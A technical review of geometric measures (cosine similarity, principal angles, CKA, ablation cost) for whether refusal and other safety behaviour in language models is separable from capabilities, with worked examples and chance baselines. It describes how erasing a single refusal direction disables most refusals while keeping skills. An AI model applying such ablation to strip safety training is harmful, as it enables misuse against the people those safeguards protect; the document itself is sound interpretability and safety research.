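# Geometric measures of whether learned safety behaviour is separable in neural networks

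## What separability means and how four measures test it

In safety training, a developer teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and to behave in other intended ways. This happens after the model has learned to predict text, and it changes weights that the model also uses for mathematics, coding and everything else. The learned safety behaviour is separable to the degree that one can tell it apart from the model's other behaviour, or change it without changing the rest. Much of the research on this question is geometric. Researchers look for a direction or region inside the network that corresponds to the behaviour, then measure its angle to other directions, its overlap with other regions, or the damage caused by removing it.

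If refusal can be isolated, a developer could monitor it with a simple detector and protect it while training the model on new material, but anyone with the weights could also remove it and keep the model's skills. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) calls this the "Paradox of Linear Separability", since a clear direction for a concept helps a developer steer the model and also helps an attacker defeat its safety training. Entangled safety behaviour would be harder to remove without harming the model's skills, but later training on other skills could damage it by accident.

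### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Among the Qwen 2.5 models studied in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), the list has 1,536 entries in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. One can treat the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is an arrow of length one, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. The combinations of two directions, for example, form a plane.

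A feature is a property of the input or planned output that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this request is harmful". Most of this work assumes that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation h is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this assumption in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

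h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than n features in that space, so some of their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from about 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

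When feature directions overlap, a reading of one feature includes cross-talk from the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and features that never take negative values. A reading along w₁ gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, where f₁ is the wanted value and the other terms are cross-talk. If only one feature is present, the cross-talk is negative, and the network can remove it by setting negative readings to zero. If all three are present equally, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is present.

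Some of this overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. For d directions in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared cosines summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions come to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in two dimensions, that is 1.5 (six ordered pairs at one quarter each). Large language models show strong superposition, according to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), so a safety direction may well have a non-zero cosine with some unrelated feature simply because the model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features need more than one direction, and these have to be compared as subspaces.

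Researchers have studied refusal more than any other safety behaviour. It is easy to score because refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". To look for it inside a model, researchers usually compute a difference in means. They run the model on harmful and on harmless prompts, average the activations of each set at one layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other.

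r = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 13 open chat models, erasing one such direction disabled most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues later found several directions, and cones of directions, with similar effects. Harm and refusal occur together on ordinary prompts, so r may represent the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

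### Four senses of "separable"

Papers on this subject use the word for different properties, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Safety behaviour is *readable* if a classifier can recognise it from the activations. The classifier is usually a probe, a simple rule fitted to labelled examples. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) uses "separability" in this sense. It fits a straight boundary between Qwen3-32B's activations on safety-critical prompts and on reasoning prompts, and defines each cluster's margin as the distance from its centre to the boundary. One safety-training method, SafeChain, widened the safety margin by 0.38 and shrank the reasoning margin by 5.26. These margins measure how easily the prompts can be sorted, not how well the model reasons or refuses. *Skin-Deep* (2026) found that its directions for harmful and benign prompts also worked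 on prompts outside the fitting set, in a check across fourteen models. It cautions, however, that separation that peaks in an early layer may reflect the input's format and have little to do with how the model produces a refusal.

A behaviour is *geometrically distinct* if its directions are at wide angles to those of other behaviour. A behaviour can be readable without being geometrically distinct, because a probe can compensate for overlap. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that linear readout can be accurate even where subspaces overlap.

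A safety behaviour is *causally distinct* if an experimenter can remove it with little damage to the network's other abilities. This is the sense of separability that matters to an attacker, and to a developer who wants to edit only one behaviour.

A safety behaviour is *stable* if it survives other training, for instance on medical text that contains no refusals. A behaviour could have the other three properties and lack this one. For example, further training might overwrite a compact, well-isolated refusal mechanism before anything else. One can test stability by training the model further and counting refusals. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) is not about safety, but it uses a geometric measure that could be applied here. It measures how far the main directions of a weight matrix turn during fine-tuning, from 0 degrees for a direction that training preserved to 90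 degrees for complete misalignment with the original direction.

Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions for claims about features in general. On their six-level scale, recovering a feature's value is level two, and changing behaviour by intervening on the feature through its claimed pathway is level five. They do not treat each level as implying the next.

### Why readable does not mean removable

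Imagine a layer that holds just two numbers, x and y. A harmful request sets x to 1 and a harmless one sets it to −1, while y holds the correct answer to a sum in the prompt. Two networks share this layer and differ in what comes after it:

- Network A refuses when x is above zero, and otherwise answers y.
- Network B refuses when x is above zero, and otherwise answers y + x + 1.

On harmless prompts x is −1, so B also answers y, and the two networks' outputs are identical. A probe with the rule "x above zero" separates harmful from harmless prompts without error in both networks. In both, the direction for harm is (1, 0) and the direction for the answer is (0, 1), so the angle between them is 90 degrees.

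If we set x to 0 on every prompt, both networks stop refusing. Network A still gets every sum right, but network B answers y + 1 and gets every sum wrong. The two networks had identical activations before the change, so no probe or angle based on those activations could have shown which network would get the sums wrong. An angle that also used the later weights could have shown this, because B computes its answer along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the harm direction.

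Trained networks have the same gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the ways a successful probe can mislead. The probe may pick up a property that merely correlates with the target, later layers may never use what it found, and a sufficiently flexible probe can exploit noise. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They broke down a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's True or False answer responds to them. The top hundred features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer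 on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. These figures come from one model and a task about truth, so they do not carry over to refusal, though the reason for the gap is general.

Orthogonality does not guarantee separability either. If r and v are orthogonal, erasing v at one layer leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer, but later layers can still be affected. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, erased one of the two, and followed the other through the network. Whichever direction they erased, the activations in later layers also lost some of the other. This can happen because the layers in between are non-linear and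 can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

Geometrically distinct directions can also have similar effects on behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct by cosine similarity. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing ability or vague instructions. Yet steering the model along any of the 11 directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much.

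### The four measures

| Measure | Input | What it ignores | Sense it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Two vectors in the same space | Their lengths, and how later layers use them | Geometrically distinct |
| Principal angles and subspace overlap | Two subspaces of the same space | Strength and sign along each direction | Geometrically distinct; stable, if one compares before and after training |
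| Linear CKA | Two sets of activations on the same inputs | Rotation, overall scale, individual directions | Stable, if one compares before and after training |
| Ablation cost | A running model, a component, a control and a capability test | Abilities outside the test | Causally distinct |

**Cosine similarity** divides the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths.

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

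For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the inner product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. Multiplying either vector by ten does not change the cosine. The vectors can be two directions at the same layer, or two weight updates written out as long lists of numbers.

Stretching a single coordinate, however, does change the score. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. If the next layer halves its weights on that coordinate, the network's output stays the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations can be undone in the next layer's weights without changing the output. An angle therefore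 depends partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

**Principal angles** extend the idea to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, with one angle for each dimension of the smaller subspace. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, showed how to compute them all at once. Their method represents each subspace as a matrix, Q_A or Q_B, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The singular values σ of the product Q_AᵀQ_B (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) are the cosines of the angles. Subspace overlap is the average of the k squared cosines, where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace.

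M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B,  cos θᵢ = σᵢ(M),  overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k

For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). M then has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the angles are 0 and about 53 degrees, and the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The overlap is high partly because any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share at least a line, so a score of this kind needs a chance baseline.

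Overlap and cosine can also disagree about the same pair of objects. An update to a weight matrix and its exact reverse span the same subspace, so their overlap is 1 but their cosine is −1. Real training can produce a milder disagreement. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the 16 leading output directions of updates from training runs on different texts and found overlaps of 0.10 to 0.22. The cosines between the whole updates were 0.001 to 0.006, except for one pair of runs that used the same documents with and without shuffled words. The paper attributes the overlaps to fine-tuning favouring certain directions whatever the data. A researcher who saw only the overlaps might have concluded that the runs had learned something in common.

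**Centered kernel alignment** (CKA) measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. For n prompts, matrix X holds the activations at one layer, with one row per prompt, and matrix Y holds the activations for the same prompts from another layer or another model. Each column is centered by subtracting its mean. The inner products between all pairs of rows in X then form an n-by-n Gram matrix K, and those in Y form L. Linear CKA is the cosine between K and L, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*.

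K = XXᵀ,  L = YYᵀ,  CKA = (sum of Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ over all i and j) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Suppose the four prompts are a harmful question, a harmful command, a harmless question and a harmless command. Layer X has one neuron, with values 1, 1, −1, −1, which tracks harm. Layer Y has that neuron and a second neuron, with values 1, −1, 1, −1, which tracks grammatical form. Every column averages zero, so none needs centring. Every entry of K is 1 or −1, so its length is 4. L has 2 on the diagonal, −2 where two prompts differ in both harm and form, and 0 elsewhere, so its length is √32, about 5.66. The products of matching entries in K and L sum to 16, so CKA is 16/(4 × 5.66), or about 0.71.

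Rotating all the activations in Y or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change this score. Kornblith and colleagues chose the measure for these properties, because two networks that differ only by a rotation arrange their inputs identically. But the score therefore can't show where in the space any particular feature lies.

CKA does not, by itself, compare a safety direction with a capability direction, because a direction is one vector and CKA needs two matrices whose rows correspond. Putting safety prompts in one matrix and mathematics prompts in the other does not work either, because nothing pairs the first safety prompt with the first mathematics prompt. For example, if each matrix has one neuron, with values 1, 1, −1, −1 in both, CKA is 1. If the second set of prompts is reordered so that its values are 1, −1, 1, −1, CKA falls to 0, although neither network has changed. *Similarity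 of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) accordingly defines this family of measures on a fixed set of inputs.

CKA can compare a model's representations of the same mathematics prompts before and after safety training, or of the same harmful prompts before and after later training. A high score means that training left the arrangement of those representations largely intact, although controlled tests have shown that the score can be misleading even in these comparisons.

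**Ablation cost** is the only one of the four that requires an intervention. For a direction r of length one, ablation subtracts from each activation its component along r:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

The experimenter then gives the altered model a capability test, such as a set of mathematics problems, and repeats the procedure with a control component in place of the target.

ablation cost = capability score after removing the control − capability score after removing the target

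If a model scores 70 per cent intact, 69 per cent with a random direction removed and 64 per cent with the refusal direction removed, the loss attributed to the refusal direction is 5 points. Without the random-direction control, the reported loss would be 6 points, which includes damage that any removal causes. The refusal rate should be reported alongside the loss, because a loss of zero is uninformative if the model still refuses. In that case, the experimenter has removed something other than refusal, or only one of several components that produce it.

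Tiwari and colleagues matched their random features to the target features only in number. Their ablation subtracts a feature's contribution to the activation, so ablating a feature that is inactive on a given prompt changes nothing. The random sets therefore left the model's output distribution almost unchanged, while the most effective set shifted it measurably. A stricter control would also match the size of the disturbance.

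The result also depends on the method of removal. In the two-number example, setting x to 0 ruined network B's arithmetic, but setting it to −1, its value on every harmless prompt, would have ended refusal in both networks without harming either one's arithmetic.

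## What similarity scores look like by chance in high dimensions

A cosine or subspace overlap means little unless we know what unrelated directions would score by chance in the same space. That baseline depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a plane are equally likely to meet at any angle, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle.

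### Two random directions

We draw two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can rotate it until one vector is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate, u₁, of the other vector. The values u₁ and −u₁ are equally likely, so the mean cosine is 0. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, and by symmetry all d have the same expected value, so the expected value of u₁² is 1/d.

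mean of cos = 0,  standard deviation of cos = 1/√d

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B have activations with 4,096 entries. For d = 4096, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and roughly 95 per cent of random pairs lie within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore 16 standard deviations from the chance mean of zero, even though the angle is still about 76 degrees. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact distribution, in which the density at a cosine of ρ is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((d − 3)/2). Under that formula, the probability of a cosine of at least 0.25 in absolute value is below 10⁻⁵⁸.

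A score can be far from chance and still describe a weak relationship. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.25, the component of the first along the second accounts for 0.25², or about 6 per cent, of the first vector's squared length. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, describes a cosine of 0.1 as one vector explaining 10 per cent of the other, but by squared length the share is 1 per cent.

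The baseline also rises with the number of comparisons. Suppose a researcher compares a refusal direction with all 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and reports the closest match. If the features were random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, would typically be about 0.06, or four standard deviations. The largest cosine between any two features in the dictionary would be about 0.09. The effect is much stronger in fewer dimensions. Cai and colleagues calculate that a cosine as large as 0.615 can arise by chance among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions.

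### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

If we allow cosines between −ε and ε, for some small ε, instead of requiring exact orthogonality, the number of directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. The probability that two random directions have a cosine outside this range is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so we expect at most about N² exp(−dε²/2) pairs outside the range. If that number is below 1, at least one set of N directions must have no such pair. N can therefore reach about exp(dε²/4), which is 28,000 for d = 4096 and ε = 0.1.

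*Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) uses a similar calculation to show that exponentially many random vectors are pairwise almost orthogonal with high probability, so a network would not need a special arrangement to achieve this. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering in 1993 that such large sets exist. Their later lower bound of exp(dε²/2), reported in *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021), guarantees about 780 million directions for the same d and ε.

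These guarantees are much weaker in smaller models. With 768 dimensions and the same tolerance, exp(dε²/2) is only 47, although 768 exactly orthogonal directions fit. Luisto notes that standard results of this kind tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that the additional directions add no new dimensions. Once a network has 4,096 linearly independent feature directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, every further direction is a linear combination of them.

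The previous section gave a lower limit on the total overlap among directions that outnumber the dimensions. It is known as the Welch bound, and one can derive it from the matrix G of inner products between N unit vectors in d dimensions. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to N, and at most d of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which makes it at least N²/d. That sum is also the sum of all squared entries of G. Subtracting the N diagonal entries and dividing by the N(N − 1) ordered pairs gives

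average squared cosine ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1))

For 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.0135. As the number of features N grows, this minimum approaches 1/√d, or 0.0156, the value for random directions. Having more features than dimensions therefore forces a typical overlap no larger than chance would produce. If a refusal direction and a mathematics direction have a cosine of 0.25, superposition alone does not explain it. Many overlaps of about 0.015 can still add up to a substantial effect, as the next section shows.

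### Random subspaces

The chance level for subspaces depends on their dimension as well as on d. A random unit vector has an expected squared component of 1/d along each axis, so its projection onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace has an expected squared length of k/d. Subspace overlap averages this quantity over perpendicular unit vectors that span the other subspace, so two random k-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of k/d. If their dimensions differ, the expected overlap is the larger dimension divided by d.

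The smallest principal angle is further from 90 degrees than the overlap suggests, because it belongs to the best-matched pair of directions in the two subspaces. When k is small compared with d, the entries of the matrix M = Q_AᵀQ_B behave like independent random numbers with standard deviation 1/√d. The largest singular value of such a k-by-k matrix is about 2√(k/d). A correction for larger k gives

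cos θ₁ ≈ 2√((k/d)(1 − k/d))

| Dimension k of each subspace, in 4,096 dimensions | Expected overlap | Approximate smallest angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 84° |
| 100 | 0.024 | 72° |
| 400 | 0.098 | 54° |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 31° |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0° |

The formula is a large-k approximation, and at k = 10 the smallest angle between a typical random pair is closer to 85 degrees. At k = 400, a smallest angle of 54 degrees is no evidence of shared structure. If each subspace has more than 2,048 dimensions, the two must share at least one direction, because their dimensions add up to more than 4,096.

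Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, computed a baseline of this kind for language models. They trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the answer the model would choose. Each probe defines a subspace with at most one dimension fewer than the number of options, so at most three for a four-option question. They then drew 100 pairs of random subspaces of matching size in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, and the principal angles averaged 88.7 degrees. A measured mean of 88 degrees would therefore be close to what two unrelated subspaces give.

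Statisticians use a related threshold, the random direction bound, to compare patterns across data sets. In *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)*, Prothero, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compute it by measuring the angles between a fixed subspace and many random directions, then taking a low percentile. A direction whose angle to the subspace exceeds the bound can't be distinguished from a random one. The larger the subspace is relative to the space around it, the lower the bound.

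*Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (Ackerman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the bound to check whether patterns found in 375 people recurred in a second group of 377, most of them close relatives of people in the first. The bound was 78.8 degrees for functional connectivity (correlated activity between brain regions) in the second group, and 80.6 degrees for structural connectivity. An angle of 76 degrees was below the bound for the structural data, which had 3,509 features, but an angle of 65 degrees was above the bound for the cognition data, which had only 45.

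The bound is somewhat lenient here because it describes single random directions, whereas principal angles come from the best matches between two whole subspaces. For example, the functional connectivity data had 3,591 features, and one of its patterns was a 57-dimensional subspace. Between two random subspaces of that size, roughly seven of the 57 principal angles would fall below 78.8 degrees. The study found 55 below its bound, which still supports the conclusion that this pattern recurred, though ten would have been much less convincing.

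### Why a near-zero cosine is weak evidence

A near-zero cosine between a safety direction and a capability direction is consistent with geometric separation, but almost any two directions chosen at random would give the same result. Poor estimates of two similar directions can also have a near-zero cosine.

Suppose the true direction vectors are a and b, and the estimates are a plus noise and b plus independent noise. In a high-dimensional space, the noise is nearly orthogonal to a, to b and to the other noise, so the inner product of the estimates stays close to a · b. Their lengths, however, increase. If R_a is the cosine between the estimate of a and a itself, and R_b is the same for b, then

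measured cosine ≈ true cosine × R_a × R_b

The noise in a difference in means shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each varying between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference between harmful and harmless prompts has length 8. With n prompts in each set, the expected squared length of the noise is 2 × 4096/n. For n = 32, that is 256, compared with 64 for the true difference. Two estimates of the same direction from separate sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts would then have a cosine of only 64/(64 + 256), or 0.2. With 512 prompts in each set, the cosine would be 0.8. If two different directions had a true cosine of 0.5, estimates from the smaller samples would have a cosine of only 0.1.

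DIVAS estimates how far noise can tilt a subspace. Prothero and colleagues create artificial data in which a signal of the estimated strength lies in a randomly oriented subspace, add noise, and try to recover the subspace. They measure the largest principal angle between the planted and recovered subspaces, repeat this 400 times, and take a high percentile of the angles, such as the 95th. A direction within that angle of the estimated subspace could lie in the true subspace. If the noise is strong enough, the same direction could also be indistinguishable from a random one, which makes the angle uninformative. DIVAS avoids this by discarding weak components until the angle is at most half the random direction bound.

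This matters for interpreting the probe results of Park and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the mean angle between the two probe subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 degrees in later ones. They conclude that the model routes the correct answer and its own choice along distinct directions. But for the TruthfulQA benchmark, the probes had only 2,208 training examples for activations with about 4,000 entries. Many different weight vectors can fit so few examples equally well, so part of the angle may be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the similar rise on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, which had 8,960 training examples. Across eight benchmarks, the angle also tended to be larger where the model's choice differed more often from the knowledge probe's, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen result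 was not statistically significant. Measuring the angle between two probes trained for the same purpose on separate data would show how much of the original angle is noise, and neuroscientists have developed tests on this principle.

Shared data can push a cosine upwards instead. Researchers often reuse the harmless average from the refusal direction r when they compute other directions, such as a direction m for mathematics:

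m = mean on mathematics prompts − mean on harmless prompts

Suppose the three averages were orthogonal vectors of equal length L. Then r and m would each have length √2 L, and their inner product would be L² because they share the harmless average. Their cosine would be 0.5, even though the harmful and mathematics averages are orthogonal. The right baseline for such a comparison is therefore 0.5 rather than 0, unless the researcher uses harmless prompts with a different average for each direction. Using separate samples from the same harmless distribution would remove only the shared sampling noise.

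### Orthogonal directions can carry related values

Even if the estimates are perfect and the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the model's activations along the two directions can still depend on each other. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove this in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, which develops tests of which concepts matter to an image classifier. They show that in three or more dimensions, orthogonality between a linear classifier's weight vector and a concept's direction does not imply that the classifier's output is statistically independent of the concept, nor does independence imply orthogonality.

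Their first counterexample is an activation drawn uniformly from the surface of a unit sphere. The first two axes are orthogonal, and the values along them are uncorrelated. But the squares of all the coordinates must sum to 1, so knowing one of these two values narrows down the other. If the first coordinate is 0, the second can be anything from −1 to 1, but if the first is 0.9, the second must lie between about −0.44 and 0.44.

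With thousands of dimensions, the dependence in this example becomes negligible. Ordinary correlation between activations is a larger concern in practice. For example, four prompts might have activations (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), where the first coordinate measures harm and the second measures how much the prompt is about chemistry. The two axes are at right angles, but the values along them have a correlation of 0.8 because the harmful prompts in this set tend to be about chemistry. In general, the covariance of the values along directions a and b is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This covariance can be far from zero even when a · b is zero.

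Park and colleagues observed this in their language models. At the layers where the two probe subspaces were nearly orthogonal, they projected the activations onto each subspace and compared the two projections using CKA. The scores were about 0.4 to 0.8, while random subspaces scored at most about 0.2. They attribute the difference to the uneven spread of the activations, which can keep two projections correlated even when the subspaces barely overlap.

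Conversely, Teneggi and Sulam construct activations whose values along two non-orthogonal directions are independent. If activations need not have length one, two dimensions are enough for an example. Let s and t be independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and let the activation be (s, t − s). The value along (1, 0) is s, and the value along (1, 1)/√2 is t/√2. These values are independent, although the cosine between the directions is 0.71. The angle between a safety direction and a capability direction therefore does not establish whether the two signals vary together across prompts, so one has to measure that on the prompts themselves.

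### Dependence on coordinates

The baselines above assume that every direction is equally likely, but vectors in trained networks point in some directions more often than others. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any processing, in 13 language models. The average cosine ranged from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT, and was 0.27 in GPT-2. Two GPT-2 tokens with a cosine of 0.25 are therefore slightly less similar than average, although 0.25 would be about seven standard deviations above the mean for random vectors in 768 dimensions.

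A shared mean raises the average cosine between embeddings. When all embeddings have length one, the average cosine over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of their average vector. Subtracting the mean before computing cosines removes this effect. Taking a difference in means also removes any component common to all activations, but a cosine between two raw activations still includes it.

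Centring does not make the spread even. Suppose 16 of 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 16 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The 16 large coordinates then hold about half of the total variance. For two random vectors with this spread, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly 1/√D, where D is an effective number of dimensions:

D = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

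Here D is about 64, so the standard deviation is 0.125. The cosine of 0.25 that was 16 standard deviations from chance is now only two standard deviations away. A researcher can get a more realistic baseline by shuffling the labels on the harmful and harmless prompts and recomputing the direction many times, because the shuffled directions reflect the uneven spread of the real activations.

Even with a good baseline, cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates. As the previous section showed, stretching one coordinate can turn a right angle into a cosine of 0.6 without changing the network's output, if the next layer compensates. An invertible change of coordinates can give two directions any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, unless they lie on the same line. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) examined this problem in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*,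 using linear models of the kind used in recommendation systems. Under one common training objective, they could rescale the coordinates of the learned embeddings without changing the predictions, which made the cosines between embeddings arbitrary.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) propose a different inner product in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with that token's unembedding vector. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Their "causal" inner product between two directions in unembedding space is xᵀC⁻¹y, and the corresponding product between two activation directions is

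⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C b

This product does not depend on the coordinates. Suppose C is the identity matrix and the activation directions are the orthogonal pair from the stretching example, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we double the first coordinate of every activation, we must halve the first coordinate of every unembedding vector to keep the scores the same. The directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and C now has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal. The causal inner product is ¼ × 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, as before.

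This product is designed so that concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are orthogonal. That makes it more meaningful than a raw cosine near the model's output, but less clearly suited to refusal. Researchers usually measure refusal directions in the middle layers, where attention and other components use the activation before it reaches the unembedding vectors. C describes only the final step, so a causal cosine between a refusal direction and a mathematics direction in a middle layer can miss how the rest of the network uses them.

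## How an angle could predict the cost of safety training

Safety training often lowers a model's scores on ordinary tasks, a drop that researchers call the alignment tax. They usually measure it after training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines it as the model's score on general benchmarks before safety training minus its score after. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026), Young proposes that a developer could predict the tax before training from the angles between a safety direction and the directions that matter for each capability. If this is right, geometrically distinct safety behaviour could also be changed with little loss of capability, which would link two senses of separability that can otherwise occur without each other.

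### Young's model

The theory describes one layer, where each activation h is a vector of d numbers. The safety direction v is a unit vector chosen so that v · h measures the safety-relevant content of h. Each capability has a score that depends on h. The capability's direction c is the gradient of that score, scaled to length one, and it points the way a small change in h raises the score fastest.

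Because of this choice, c depends on how later layers use the activation, so it would differ between the two networks in the earlier two-number example even though their activations were identical.

Safety training shifts the activation by some vector δ. Young limits the length of δ to a budget B, because common training methods penalise a model for moving its output probabilities too far from the original ones. For small shifts,

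safety gain ΔS = v · δ,  capability change ΔC = c · δ,  ‖δ‖ ≤ B

The tax rate τ is the squared length of v's projection onto the capability subspace, which contains all combinations of the capability directions. If there is only one capability direction, at an angle α to v, τ is cos²α.

### The best trade at each angle

To find the largest safety gain for a given capability change, we can split both vectors into a part along c and a part perpendicular to it. Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to c for which v = cos α c + sin α u. The shift is δ = ΔC c + w, where w is perpendicular to c and, because of the budget, no longer than √(B² − ΔC²). Multiplying out v · δ gives

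ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α (u · w) ≤ ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The two sides are equal when w points along u and uses the rest of the budget, so each point on this frontier can be reached by some shift. The table uses B = 1, so the largest possible safety gain is 1 at every angle, and the shift v achieves it.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain if capability stays fixed | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
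|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 75° | 0.067 | 0.97 | +0.26 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 105° | 0.067 | 0.97 | −0.26 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At 90 degrees, the developer can use the whole budget for safety without affecting the capability. At 75 degrees, the shift that is best for safety also raises the capability by 0.26, and keeping the capability unchanged reduces the safety gain by about 3 per cent. At 0 degrees, the frontier is ΔS = ΔC, so safety and the capability can only rise or fall together.

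Young calls the trade-off at 0 degrees "linear and unavoidable", and states that any safety gain requires a capability loss when the tax rate τ is 1. By the formula, however, more safety brings more capability at 0 degrees. Safety and capability conflict at 180 degrees, but τ is the same at both angles because the cosine is squared. Young does derive a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety, although τ itself can never be negative.

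τ measures how much safety gain a developer gives up by holding every capability fixed. Under that constraint, the largest possible gain is B√(1 − τ), whatever the signs of the cosines. A developer who only wants to prevent capability losses may give up less, or nothing, as at 75 degrees.

Young also predicts that the loss on each task will be proportional to its own squared cosine. But if training moves the activation straight along v, the same equations give a change of B cos α, which isn't squared and can be positive or negative. Two tasks with cosines of 0.2 and −0.2 both have a tax rate of 0.04, yet one improves by 0.2B and the other worsens by 0.2B. Scaling each gradient to length one also removes information about how steeply the task's score responds, so two tasks at the same angle could lose very different amounts.

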